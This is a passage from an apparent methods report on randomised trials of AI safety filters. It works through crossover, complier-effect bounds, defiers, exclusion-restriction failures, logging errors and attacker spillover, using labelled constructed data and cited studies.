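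Crossover probably runs mostly in opposite directions in access trials and safeguard trials. AI tools help people do what they want, so in an access trial the controls are tempted to break the rules. A harm filter gets in some users' way, so in a safeguard trial we should expect more opt-outs in the assigned arm, with leakage into the control arm coming mainly from administrators worried about safety. Access trials are therefore more useful for learning how to detect crossover than for predicting how much a safeguard trial will have.

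### A laboratory trial with little crossover

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most tightly controlled access trials, run by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the trial gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of the novices, 77 could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

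The controls worked on laptops and phones supplied by the study. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the devices and the network. Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites people used. The two arms worked in separate spaces. The researchers also forbade controls to use AI for the tasks at home. They could not enforce this, so they asked about it in an exit survey.

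Of the 76 controls, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had used one once, and two said they had used one occasionally. The other seven did not answer. In the AI arm, two people withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools. If the controls who answered told the truth, leakage was between 5% and 14%, depending on how many of the other seven used AI. The complier share was therefore between 83% and 92%, so crossover multiplied the sample size the trial needed by between 1.2 and 1.5.

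Those figures count any AI use as crossover, which is crude. A control participant who asked a chatbot one question in eight weeks received very little of the treatment. But so did some people in the AI arm, where use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

For their main analysis, Hong and colleagues chose the treatment policy strategy from the clinical guideline E9(R1), so they counted everyone in their assigned arm. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five controls (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9). Dividing this difference by the complier share would give a complier effect between −1.5 and −1.7 points. The choice between the ITT and complier effects hardly matters here because the sampling error is much larger than the gap between them.

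The choice of who to include mattered more. A second, per-protocol analysis included only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. The table shows the results for cell culture, in which participants had to keep human cells alive through several transfers.

| Analysis | AI arm: success | Controls: success | One-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
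| Per-protocol | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only the per-protocol result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Hong and colleagues present it as the effect under ideal adherence, but like any per-protocol comparison, it can be biased by who drops out. A participant whose cells keep dying may stop coming, and access to AI could affect who gives up.

Keeping crossover this low took a lot of supervision. According to an account by one of the trial's senior authors, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Only part of the money went on preventing crossover, but no developer could supervise 10,000 customers in a laboratory. Even with this supervision, the treatment changed during the trial, as the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude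 Opus 4.1 in the final week.

### A trial on Reddit

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested something closer to a safeguard. Working with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, they invited 7,393 users to talk to a chatbot about their online behaviour. Each user had recently posted a comment that moderators removed and a classifier rated as toxic. They randomised the 893 who agreed, assigning 553 to a conversation with one of five versions of the bot and 340 to a control group that heard nothing more.

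The controls could not reach the bot, so only users assigned to it could cross over. Nobody was paid, and some assigned users never answered the opening question. In at least a quarter of the conversations, each side sent at most one message.

Foote and colleagues compared the users' behaviour in the four weeks before and after the removed comment. They found no statistically significant effect on the average toxicity of comments, the share of toxic comments or how much people posted. Later removals by moderators and suspensions from the site did not differ significantly either. They compared users by assigned condition, so the result is an ITT effect that includes people who ignored the bot.

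In the second wave of the trial, 34% of the conversations that got a reply included some self-reflection, and a few users promised to do better. But users who reflected did not improve measurably more than users who didn't. That comparison is also not randomised, and users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the bot.

Most of the refusals came before assignment, when 88% of those invited did not take part. If the researchers had assigned people before inviting them, the complier share would have been at most 12%, and the trial would have needed about 69 times as many people as one with full compliance. Asking for consent first takes only about eight invitations per participant, but the result then describes only people willing to talk to a bot. The wording of the invitation also changed who they were, as 20% accepted when it mentioned the removed comment,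 compared with 9% when it proposed a general chat.

A safeguard trial that relies on volunteers has the same weakness. Customers who would switch the filter off may decline to join, so opt-outs would be much rarer in the trial than in the later rollout.

As people come to depend on AI, more of them may stay out of access trials or keep some of their tasks out. Paskov and colleagues cite a 2025 trial of experienced open-source programmers, by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, as one in which AI did not improve performance. A programmer who hates working without AI could refuse to join such a trial, or could join but hold back the tasks that would be most tedious unaided. Because people make these choices before assignment, the arms would still be comparable, but the estimate would leave out the work for which AI matters most.

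### One person with several accounts

Developers usually randomise online trials by account, and one person can have several accounts. If a separate coin flip assigns each account, someone with two accounts has a one-in-two chance of being in both arms. With three accounts, the chance is three in four.

This can make a useless filter look effective. In another constructed example, 1,000 people have two accounts each, and each arm has about 1,000 accounts. About 500 people have one account in each arm. Suppose the filter blocks 20 of them, who then make the same requests from their unprotected accounts and cause the same incidents there. The incident rate falls by 2 points in the arm assigned to the filter and rises by 2 points in the control arm. The estimated effect is therefore −4 points, although the filter has prevented no incidents.

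The remedy is to randomise people instead of accounts, so that all of a person's accounts get the same assignment. The developer then has to link accounts through payment details, phone numbers or devices. These links are never complete, and some users will object to them. A person can also hold an account with a competitor, which linking will not reveal.

### Enforcing the assignment

A developer that runs its own servers can apply the filter on them, remove the off switch for the arm assigned to the filter, and hide the filter from the control arm. The table shows what each restriction would save in the constructed trial if the effect among compliers stayed the same.

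| What the developer blocks (constructed data) | Complier share | Sample needed, relative to full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 2.0 times |
| Controls obtaining the safeguard | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| Assigned deployments switching it off | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.0 times |

Removing the off switch prevents more crossover here than blocking leakage would, because opt-outs are more common. It is also easier to justify than refusing a safeguard to a worried customer who asks for it.

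The main drawback of enforcing the safeguard is that outcomes are missing for customers who leave. If 5% of the assigned arm left, that arm's incident rate could lie anywhere in a range 5 points wide, which is more than the ITT effect of 3.55 points. A little crossover that the developer can see may do less damage than losing customers. Enforcement also changes the estimand from the effect of offering the safeguard to the effect of requiring it, and developers can't enforce it on models that customers run on their own machines.

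### Recording what each deployment runs

If the developer lets people cross over, it needs to know who did. An exposure log records, for each request, whether the filter checked it and which version did so. A record of each customer's settings is not enough, because a filter that is switched on can still miss requests during an outage or through an older interface. Detailed logs take up storage and intrude on privacy, and some organisations' contracts may forbid them. Daily counts of checked and unchecked requests would be less intrusive and enough to estimate most of the stratum shares.

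Logs don't record what participants do on other systems, so the laboratory trial needed its survey. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest a similar "amnesty", in which participants can admit after the trial to breaking the rules without penalty. The practitioners would use these admissions to exclude data, and would remove participants caught by monitoring. These exclusions would make it another per-protocol analysis, so it is better to keep everyone in the analysis and use the admissions to estimate leakage.

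The bounds for the two kinds of complier also depend on knowing which deployments had their own filter before the trial, so the developer has to ask customers about this before assigning deployments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that baseline data collected after randomisation introduce bias. For example, a customer that hears it is about to get the new safeguard may remove its old filter before answering.

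A single question at sign-up takes little effort, but not everyone will answer it. In the constructed trial, the answers lowered the upper end of the range for own-filter compliers from +12.0 points to +5.0 and left the lower end at −3.5. Suppose 30% of deployments of every kind did not reply. They would form a third slice that contains both kinds of complier and 93 of the 310 incidents, all of which could belong to own-filter compliers. The upper end would then rise to +7.1, which is still well below the +12.0 without a survey, so even an incomplete survey would be useful.

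### Randomising organisations

Within an organisation, people share accounts, settings and advice. If half the staff have the safeguard, an administrator may switch it on for the rest. The same guidelines recommend choosing a unit of randomisation that matches the way people influence one another. Here, that would mean giving everyone in an organisation the same assignment. A developer that wants to measure this influence could randomise in two stages, first organisations and then the users within them.

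Randomising whole organisations reduces leakage but loses precision. With ten installations in each and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the design effect is again 1.9. Suppose that 20% of assigned installations opt out either way, and that randomising organisations would cut leakage from 30% to 10%. The sample needed, relative to full compliance with independent installations, is:

- randomising installations: 1 / 0.50² = 4.0 times
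- randomising organisations: 1.9 / 0.70² = 3.9 times

The two options need about the same sample size. If the correlation were 0.05, randomising organisations would need only 3.0 times the sample. The developer can estimate the correlation from past incidents before it decides. It may still prefer to randomise organisations if it doubts that its logs would show leakage between colleagues.

### Delaying access

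Controls have less reason to seek out a safeguard if they know they will soon get it. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway, and that researchers rarely take advantage of this. Paskov and colleagues treat such releases as natural experiments when capacity or geography, rather than users' characteristics, determines who goes first. Randomising the order is safer, because if a developer starts with one region, attackers may happen to be targeting another.

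Suppose the developer randomly divides the 10,000 deployments into four groups of 2,500 and gives the safeguard to one more group each month. In the first month, it compares 2,500 deployments that have the safeguard with 7,500 that don't, which is 75% as informative as an even split. The second month has an even split, the third reverses the first month's proportions and is equally informative, and the fourth has no controls left. The design can show what the safeguard does in its first three months, but not whether users learn to get around it after a year. Some customers may also put off risky work or bring it forward because they know when they will get the safeguard.

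Delay also answers part of the ethical objection to a control group, because everyone eventually gets the safeguard. Delay is hardest to defend when the danger is already serious. The account that METR published urges companies to deploy safeguards before they are urgently needed, so that there is time to test them and reduce false alarms. That early period would also be the best time for a randomised rollout, because a few months' delay would do the least harm.

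### Randomising encouragement

Sometimes a developer can't impose a safeguard or withhold it, perhaps because customers run the model themselves or because the safeguard protects people at risk of suicide. The developer can then make the safeguard available to everyone and randomise who is encouraged to use it, as the Indiana clinic did when it sent letters about flu shots to randomly chosen doctors. The encouragement could be a reminder, a discount or a button that installs the filter in one step.

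The complier share is then how much the encouragement raises uptake, which is usually small. If 10% of customers install the filter unprompted and 25% do so after a reminder, the share is 0.15. A trial that would need 5,000 deployments under full compliance then needs 44 times as many, or about 220,000. A one-step installer that raised uptake to 40% would reduce that to about 56,000, so a pilot that compares several kinds of encouragement could soon save more deployments than it uses.

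The result applies only to customers whom that particular encouragement can persuade, so it is weak evidence about those who would install the filter only if the law required it. Like the announcement email, the reminder might also violate the exclusion restriction by making readers more careful. Sending the control group a message of similar length on another subject would make the arms more alike, but would not remove the effect of reading about the danger.

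## Whether the assumptions about behaviour hold in AI deployments

A well-designed trial can reduce crossover, but it can't make operators respond to their assignments as the complier effect and the bounds require. If some operators do the opposite of what the developer assigns, or if a notice by itself changes their behaviour, the figure of −5.07 points is wrong. The size of the error depends on how many of these operators there are and how many compliers there are.

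### Operators who do the opposite

Monotonicity fails if an administrator would enable the filter when left alone but would switch it off if the developer imposed it. Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity*, links such behaviour to reactance, the tendency to resist pressure, and mentions the deployment of AI systems as a setting where it may be prominent. The filter's settings could also explain this behaviour, because an administrator who seeks out the filter will probably adjust it first, whereas an imposed filter comes with default settings and may block too much.

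Let E stand for the average effect of running the safeguard on each type. Assignment takes the safeguard away from defiers, so their effect enters the ratio with a minus sign:

reported effect = (p(complier) × E(complier) − p(defier) × E(defier)) / (p(complier) − p(defier))

Suppose 73% of deployments are compliers, for whom the safeguard lowers the incident rate by 5 points, and 3% are defiers, for whom it raises the rate by 5 points. The difference in uptake is still 70 points, but the ratio is

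(0.73 × −5 − 0.03 × 5) / 0.70 = −5.43

The error of 0.43 points equals the share of defiers times the gap between the effects on compliers and defiers, divided by the difference in uptake. It would be zero if the safeguard helped defiers as much as compliers. *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (2021) bases its sensitivity analysis on the same two quantities, the share of defiers and how far they differ from compliers.

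The data limit both quantities. In the constructed trial, no more than 10% of deployments can be defiers, because defiers in the control arm run the safeguard and only 10% of controls do. Those controls contribute 0.9 points to their arm's incident rate, and the assigned deployments without the safeguard contribute 1.5 points to theirs. The most extreme ways of dividing these incidents are:

- 1.5% of deployments are defiers, all of which have an incident without the safeguard and none with it. The complier effect is then (−3.55 − 1.5) / 0.715 = −7.1 points.
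- 10% of deployments are defiers, and none of them has an incident without the safeguard. The complier effect is then (−3.55 + 0.9) / 0.80 = −3.3 points.

Kédagni, Wu and Cui (2024), in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance*, derive sharp bounds without monotonicity for outcomes of any kind. Zhu (2021), in *Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment effects*, warns that a small share of defiers can reverse the sign of the effect. That cannot happen here, because defiers could account for at most 0.9 of the 3.55 points, but it could happen in a trial whose arms had similar incident rates.

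De Chaisemartin (2017), in *Tolerating defiance?*, shows that the ratio can still be useful when there are defiers. Suppose a subgroup of the compliers matches the defiers in both number and average effect. The two groups cancel out in the formula, and the ratio is the average effect on the remaining compliers. For a yes-or-no outcome, such a subgroup exists if the average effect on defiers has the same sign as the ratio. So if the filter prevents incidents among defiers too, −5.07 is the average effect on some group of compliers that makes up 70% of deployments. But we can't tell whether a complier belongs to that group just from knowing what it would run in each arm.

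It seems plausible that most safeguards affect compliers and defiers in the same direction, because an administrator who would choose the filter unprompted probably has some use for it. But the new filter could do harm if it replaced a better one. A developer that is unsure of the sign can instead consider how much the effects on the two groups might differ. De Chaisemartin shows that if the gap is small enough, the effect on defiers must have the same sign as the ratio. In the constructed trial, a gap of up to 4.4 points is small enough, even with 10% defiers.

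### Defiers in the Oregon lottery

Defiers are hard to find because each deployment is observed in only one arm. *Causal Inference with Auxiliary Observations*, by Ota, Hoshino and Otsu, looks for them in Oregon's lottery for Medicaid places. Only about 30% of the winners enrolled, and losers could still get into another Medicaid programme. Some people may therefore have enrolled only because they lost, which would make them defiers.

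Ota and his co-authors used records of who had received another kind of public assistance in the year before the lottery. They estimated that 37% of people were compliers, 6% always-takers, 50% never-takers and 8% defiers. Allowing for defiers reduced the estimated effect of Medicaid on the chance of an outpatient visit from 21.0 to 16.3 percentage points. Five of the 21 effects that were significant under monotonicity were no longer significant.

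The new estimates are less precise, which explains part of that loss. They also require the strong assumption that earlier public assistance is unrelated to outcomes among people of the same type. Families who received that assistance may differ in health from other applicants of the same type, so the 8% figure is suggestive evidence of defiers rather than a firm count.

A developer that previously offered the safeguard as an option could use a simpler version of the method. If deployments in the control arm carry on as before, the developer can directly count the defiers, which are deployments that ran the safeguard before the trial but do not run it now that they are assigned to it. For a new safeguard, the developer would need records of a similar one and assumptions like those in the Oregon analysis.

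Caro-Burnett proposes randomising two kinds of encouragement instead. Suppose, as a constructed example, that a friendly notice produces 70% compliers and 1% defiers, while a stern one produces 55% and 6%. The developer sees only the differences in uptake, 69 and 49 points. If the effects are again −5 and +5 points, assignment lowers incidents by 3.55 points with the friendly notice and 3.05 with the stern one. Dividing the difference between these effects by the difference in uptake gives

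(−3.55 + 3.05) / (0.69 − 0.49) = −2.5 points

This is an average over the deployments whose response depends on the notice, three-quarters of them compliers. Neither notice's own ratio, −5.1 or −6.2, lies between the two true effects. But the method requires that the friendly notice produce at least as many compliers as the stern one and no more defiers. The developer cannot check this directly. With half the deployments receiving each kind of notice, this example would also need about 100 times the sample of a trial with full compliance.

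### When the notice itself changes behaviour

The exclusion restriction fails if, for example, a notice about the new safeguard makes never-takers vet their users more carefully. If assignment alone lowers the incident rate by 1 point among the 30% of deployments whose condition it leaves unchanged, the complier effect is overstated by

0.30 × 1 / 0.70 = 0.43 points

and the true figure is −4.64 instead of −5.07.

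The error could go the other way. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, considers pupils who leave school despite a law requiring them to stay, and who put effort into avoiding detection. A user who rejects the filter may similarly put effort into hiding risky requests. Always-takers can respond too. Jones describes students who would attend college even without a tuition subsidy, and for whom receiving one changes how much they need to work afterwards. An organisation that would have paid full price for the safeguard could similarly spend a discount on other precautions.

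These errors grow as the complier share falls. In Jones's illustration, there are two always-takers for every complier, and the subsidy lowers always-takers' earnings by about 5%. Correcting for this raises the estimated return to college from 22% to 32%. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) simulates a trial in which only 15% of units comply. Assignment has an effect of 0.50 on compliers and 0.20 on the other 85%. By the formula above, the ratio would be 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.63, more than three times the effect on compliers.

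Giving less weight to slices with few compliers reduced the bias in that simulation, which suggests a partial remedy. In the earlier example, 85% of organisations' installations are compliers, compared with 60% of individual accounts, so a direct effect of 1 point would distort the result by 0.18 points for organisations and 0.67 for accounts. The developer could report organisations separately, but that estimate would describe only the compliers among organisations' installations.

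An analyst can also drop the exclusion restriction and keep monotonicity, as Kédagni and colleagues do in another set of bounds. Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin's bounds for truncation by death, which Kosuke Imai developed further in 2008, use similar reasoning. Without the restriction, the analyst no longer knows the always-takers' incident rate in the assigned arm or the never-takers' rate in the control arm. Compliers could account for all of the 4.0 points of incidents among assigned deployments with the safeguard, or for none of them, and the same is true of the 8.15 points among controls without it.

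| Constructed data: effect of assignment, in points | Restriction holds | Direct effect of at most 1 point either way | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compliers | −5.07 | −5.50 to −4.64 | −11.6 to +5.7 |
| Unprotected compliers | −11.9 to −5.7 | −12.2 to −5.2 | −14.3 to +8.0 |
| Own-filter compliers | −3.5 to +12.0 | −3.8 to +12.8 | −5.0 to +20.0 |

Without a restriction, the range for unprotected compliers is more than three times as wide and no longer shows that the safeguard helps them. But a notice is unlikely to have effects as large as that range allows. The notice would have to lower the incident rate of always-takers and never-takers by an average of 11.8 points to account for the whole complier effect, over twice what the filter appears to achieve among compliers. The middle column seems a more reasonable basis for a decision, provided the developer has some evidence for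 the 1-point limit.

A developer can measure the effect of the notice itself by randomising it separately. Jones proposes giving some students cash equal to a college subsidy without requiring them to attend, to isolate the effect of the money. Similarly, a developer could send some controls the same safety advice without offering the safeguard. If the advice does not change what they run, the difference in outcomes between them and the other controls is the effect of the advice. *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* (2019) instead uses outcomes from before the trial as a proxy for what people would have experienced without assignment. This does not require an extra group in the trial, but incident rates may have changed since then for other reasons.

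Even after a correct adjustment for always-takers and never-takers, the estimate for compliers is the combined effect of the notice and the filter, because they receive both. Blinding would help separate the two effects, but practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues say it is often infeasible in trials of AI access because participants can see that they are using AI. A background filter is easier to conceal, at least until it blocks something, but operators who don't know about it can't decide whether to keep it.

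### Dropping one filter and failing to install the other

An organisation might remove its own filter when the developer offers the new one, then never finish installing the replacement. It would run its own filter in the control arm and nothing extra in the assigned arm. The irrelevant-alternatives assumption rules out this stratum, whose members we can call droppers. Once they are possible, three of the observed groups contain these mixtures:

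| Observed group (constructed data) | Strata it contains |
|---|---|
| Assigned, nothing extra: 15% | Never-takers with nothing extra; droppers |
| Control, own filter: 25% | Own-filter never-takers; own-filter compliers; droppers |
| Control, nothing extra: 65% | Never-takers with nothing extra; unprotected compliers |

There are now six unknown shares but still only five independent equations. Own-filter compliers could be from 5% to 20% of deployments, with droppers making up the difference. The data also no longer determine the incident rate without the safeguard for either kind of complier, because the analyst can't subtract the never-takers separately.

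The estimate of the overall complier effect is also wrong. Droppers never run the new safeguard, but they lose their old one when assigned to the new one. Suppose 3% of deployments are droppers, with an incident rate of 4% with their own filter and 10% without it. They add 0.18 points to the assigned arm's rate. The true complier effect is then (−3.55 − 0.18) / 0.70 = −5.33 points, so the ratio understates the benefit.

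With those figures, the range for unprotected compliers would be −11.8 to −5.9 points, almost the same as before. The range for own-filter compliers would be −3.4 to +14.8 points, because the same 310 incidents could have occurred in only 1,700 deployments instead of 2,000. A few droppers therefore hardly affect the finding that the safeguard helps unprotected customers, but they make the comparison with existing filters more uncertain.

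People sometimes change alternatives in this way. Heinesen, Hvid and colleagues (2022), in *Instrumental variables with unordered treatments*, studied applicants just above and below the admission cutoffs for fields of study in Norway and Denmark. Some people, whom they call irrelevance defiers, respond to an offer in one field by choosing another. The study found violations of this kind in Denmark but little sign of them in Norway.

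Heinesen and colleagues also found that the resulting bias is often small, because it depends on the number of such people multiplied by how much their gains differ from those of compliers. A safeguard trial can't rely on that result, because they had a separate instrument for each field, whereas the developer randomises only the offer of its own safeguard. Droppers therefore bias the ratio by the full effect of losing their filter, even if a filter would affect every deployment equally.

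The most useful precaution is to tell customers to keep their old filter until the new one is working. The developer can also record who had a filter before the trial and contact assigned customers who now have none. If that prompts them to finish the installation, they become compliers, which prevents some incidents and simplifies the analysis.

### What counts as running the safeguard

The calculations so far assume that everyone who runs the safeguard runs the same version. But controls may have an older copy or one that checks only some requests. Suppose the leaked copies in the constructed trial are older, and the always-takers' incident rate is 9% with those copies but would be 7% with the current version. Assignment to the safeguard then improves their protection, which violates the exclusion restriction. Subtracting 0.7 points for them instead of 0.9 gives a complier effect of −4.79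 points.

That figure compares the current version with running no version at all. The developer could also define the safeguard as the current version only. Nobody in the control arm has it, so 80% of deployments are compliers, and their average effect is −3.55 / 0.80 = −4.44 points. This compares the current version with whatever deployments would otherwise run, including the old copy. It is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release the update, while the first figure is closer to what someone needs when deciding whether to have the safeguard at all.

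If a control deployment installs another company's filter, the analyst should count it as the deployment's own filter, not as leakage. Counting it as the new safeguard would make the always-takers' incident rate depend partly on the rival filter's quality. The developer should settle such cases before it sees the outcomes, so that it can't choose the definition that makes its product look best.

Updates to the underlying model during a trial change what the result means. Suppose assignment lowers the incident rate by 6 points in the first half of the trial and by 1.1 points in the second, after an update that makes the model refuse more dangerous requests. The average reduction is 3.55 points, but the developer is about to release the filter with the updated model, where its effect appears to be much smaller. Reporting the ITT effect separately for each period would show this.

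Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want AI providers to guarantee fixed model versions during a study, or at least to identify each version. A developer testing its own safeguard controls both the model and the filter, so it has less excuse for not knowing which combination each deployment ran. If it keeps the old combination available, it can also repeat the test if the results are surprising.

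### Errors in the logs

The ratio is only as accurate as the recorded difference in uptake. Suppose 20% of controls obtained the safeguard, but the logs show only 10%. The developer then divides the ITT effect of −3.55 points by 0.70 instead of 0.60, and reports a complier effect of −5.07 points instead of −5.92. The logging error does not change the ITT effect.

The bounds also change if the logs record the hidden 10% as running nothing extra, because the developer then estimates the share of unprotected compliers at 50% when it is 40%. If the hidden always-takers have the same 9% incident rate as those in the logs, the corrected range is −12.6 to −7.1 points for unprotected compliers and −3.5 to +7.5 points for own-filter compliers. In this case, the faulty logs make the safeguard look worse for both groups than it is.

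Other logging errors exaggerate the estimated effect. If the logs omit one in ten users of the safeguard in each arm, recorded uptake falls from 80% and 10% to 72% and 9%, and the ratio changes from −5.07 to −3.55 / 0.63 = −5.63 points. If recorded uptake is instead too low by the same number of percentage points in both arms, the difference in uptake remains 70 points and the ratio is still −5.07, but the estimated shares of always-takers and never-takers are wrong.

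Logs can also be more accurate for deployments that have incidents. For example, the developer may discover while investigating an incident that a filter was off and correct the record, while similar mistakes elsewhere go unnoticed. This moves incidents out of the group recorded as running the safeguard and makes that group's incident rate too low. To avoid this, the developer should check a random sample of deployments in both arms, whether or not they had an incident, and use it to estimate the error rates in the logs.

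### Checking the assumptions against the data

Some failures of these assumptions produce impossible estimates. For example, the share of compliers can come out negative when the analyst calculates it by subtracting one arm's share from the other's, as Miratrix and colleagues do. Suppose 9% of assigned deployments in a slice run nothing extra, compared with 4% of controls. Subtracting the assigned share from the control share gives −5% as the share of unprotected compliers. With 1,000 deployments in each arm of the slice, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the negative result is very unlikely to be due to chance. One possible explanation is droppers, and another is defiers that run nothing extra when assigned the safeguard.

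An analyst who automatically sets negative shares to zero would hide this evidence, so it is worth comparing them with their standard errors first.

The incident data can also be used to check the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, with a test that Kédagni and colleagues trace back to Balke and Pearl. If both assumptions hold, each difference between the arms in this table is the share of deployments that are compliers and have that outcome, so it cannot be negative.

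| Constructed data | Assigned arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the safeguard, has an incident | 4.0% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Runs the safeguard, has no incident | 76.0% | 9.1% | 66.9 |
| Does not run it, has an incident | 1.5% | 8.15% | 6.65 |
| Does not run it, has no incident | 18.5% | 81.85% | 63.35 |

For the last two rows, the difference is the control arm's share minus the assigned arm's. All four differences are positive, so the data do not contradict the assumptions. A negative difference would mean that some deployments were defiers or that assignment affected incidents other than through use of the safeguard. Kédagni and colleagues applied tests of this kind to a randomised information experiment by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, and rejected the assumptions taken together. The remaining assumptions fit the data if either monotonicity or the exclusion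 restriction was dropped, so they could not determine which of the two had failed.

When most deployments are compliers, passing such a test is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold. The third difference in the table would turn negative only if more than 41% of the assigned deployments without the safeguard had an incident, and the actual figure is 7.5%. The test would not detect a notice that changed their incident rate by a point or two. Running the test within slices helps, particularly in slices with few compliers, where a smaller violation can turn a difference negative.

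The most direct way to check whether the notice itself affects incidents is to study deployments that cannot run the filter, perhaps because they connect through an old interface. The developer can randomise these deployments and send the usual notice to the assigned ones. Any difference in incident rates between the two arms, beyond chance, must come from something other than the filter. But with 1,000 such deployments in each arm and an incident rate of 8%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, the developer would need around 12,000 deployments in each arm, which is more than the entire constructed trial.

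## When a safeguard affects deployments that do not run it

Even if operators respond to their assignments exactly as the assumptions require, a trial can mislead if one deployment's safeguard changes how many incidents another has, which is called spillover. People sometimes call this leakage too, but the affected deployment still runs the same software as before, unlike a control that obtains the safeguard. *Spatiotemporal effects on dengue incidence based on a large cluster randomized study* points out that spillover also works the other way, when neighbours without an intervention affect people who have received it.

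Principal strata can handle crossover because even an always-taker has one outcome under each assignment. With spillover, this may no longer hold, because a deployment's outcome can also depend on how the developer assigns all the others. The problem won't show up in the logs, because the control's own software has not changed.

### Attackers who move to unprotected deployments

A separate constructed trial has no crossover and two arms of 5,000 deployments. If no deployment ran the safeguard, each arm would have 450 incidents (9%). The safeguard prevents 200 incidents in the assigned arm, but the attackers behind 100 of them succeed against deployments in the control arm instead. The assigned arm then has 250 incidents (5%) and the control arm 550 (11%), so the trial shows an effect of −6 percentage points. If every deployment ran the safeguard and the attackers had no other targets, the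 incident rate would fall from 9% to 5%, an effect of −4 points. The trial therefore overstates the effect of a full rollout by half.

Neither figure measures the safeguard's overall effect during the trial, which was 800 incidents instead of 900, or one fewer per 100 deployments. If all 200 incidents had moved, the trial would have shown a difference of −8 points even though the safeguard had not reduced the total.

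Randomising people instead of accounts stops one user from being in both arms, but an attacker can still try one company's chatbot after another. Labour economists have a similar problem with job-placement schemes. *The Network Propensity Score* (2022) describes an experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues in which such a scheme may have helped participants at the expense of other job seekers in a tight labour market.

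The assumption that attackers have nowhere left to go after a full rollout is strong, because they can switch to another developer's system. If half of the prevented incidents moved to a competitor, the developer's own incident rate would still fall by 4 points, but total harm would fall by the equivalent of only 2 points.

Spillover can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. Suppose the filter adds the addresses of suspected attackers to a blocklist that every deployment uses, and this prevents 100 incidents among the controls. The controls' incident rate falls to 7%, and the trial's estimated effect is only −2 points.

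| Constructed data | Assigned arm | Control arm | Difference in the trial | Effect of protecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 5% | 9% | −4 | −4 |
| Half the prevented incidents move | 5% | 11% | −6 | −4 |
| Shared blocklist | 5% | 7% | −2 | −4 |

The last row assumes that the blocklist gives no extra protection to deployments that already run the filter. If it does protect them further, and a full rollout makes the list longer, the benefit of protecting everyone would be more than 4 points. A developer that read −2 as the whole benefit might withdraw a filter that was also protecting customers who had never installed it.

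### Why a small trial can hide displacement

The lottery study assumes that one student's result does not depend on another's offer. In a footnote, Miratrix and colleagues call this "somewhat suspect", because the students are one another's classmates. Like much of the education literature, they treat such influence as minimal when a study covers only some of the students in larger institutions. That seems reasonable for a big ordinary high school, but it is less convincing for the small early colleges, where lottery winners could make up a good part of a year group.

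By the same reasoning, a safeguard trial can miss displaced incidents. Suppose the developer has a million deployments and tries the filter on 5,000 of them, with another 5,000 as controls. If the 100 displaced incidents spread evenly over all the unprotected deployments, the control arm gets only about half an incident from displacement. The trial then shows −4 points, which is the right answer for a full rollout, but the developer has no way of noticing that half the incidents the filter kept out of the protected deployments happened to other customers instead.

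If the provider next offers the filter only to paying customers, who are half of the total, it would expect from the trial that the average incident rate will fall by 2 percentage points. The average would actually fall by 1 point, and the rate among customers without the filter would rise from 9% to 11%.

Paskov and colleagues rated threats to trials of AI access. They rated interference, which they define to include contamination and spillover, as well known in other fields but said the standard remedies are inadequate for studies of language models. Two of the researchers rated each threat independently, a third settled disagreements, and they present the ratings as judgements. The ratings do not include a rate of displacement, and sharing tips about using AI is different from attacking a weaker target. A developer would have to measure displacement among its own customers.

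### Randomising clusters

If spillover stays within identifiable groups, a condition statisticians call partial interference, the developer can randomise the groups. In the displacement example, suppose each attacker moves only between companies in one industry, and the developer assigns whole industries to the filter or to control. Attackers in a protected industry can't move to an unprotected company, so the control industries keep their rate of 9% and the trial correctly shows an effect of −4 points.

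It is hard to find groups of deployments that attackers don't move between. In the dengue trial, the clusters bordered one another, so the assumption of no spillover between them was open to question. Village trials can leave empty space between clusters, but an online attacker can switch to another industry or country in minutes. Larger clusters keep more of this movement within a cluster but make estimates less precise. With 50 industries of 200 deployments each, a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes in the same industry gives a design effect of 3.0.

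Crossover adds a problem that randomising clusters does not solve. Kang and Keele (2018), in *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance*, study a deworming programme in Kenyan schools. The tablets killed worms in the children who took them and reduced the number of worms in the environment, so children who did not take them could benefit as well. Kang and Keele prove that the usual ratio, the ITT effect divided by the complier share, is then equal to

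effect on compliers + (always-takers / compliers) × spillover on always-takers + (never-takers / compliers) × spillover on never-takers

where the effect on compliers includes what they gain from their peers' treatment. Suppose the main constructed trial had randomised whole organisations and produced the same figures. If protected colleagues lowered the incident rate of always-takers and never-takers by 1 point, the effect on compliers would be −4.64 points instead of −5.07, the same correction as for a notice that makes operators more careful. If attackers instead moved to the never-takers and raised their rate by 2 points, the effect on compliers would be −5.64.

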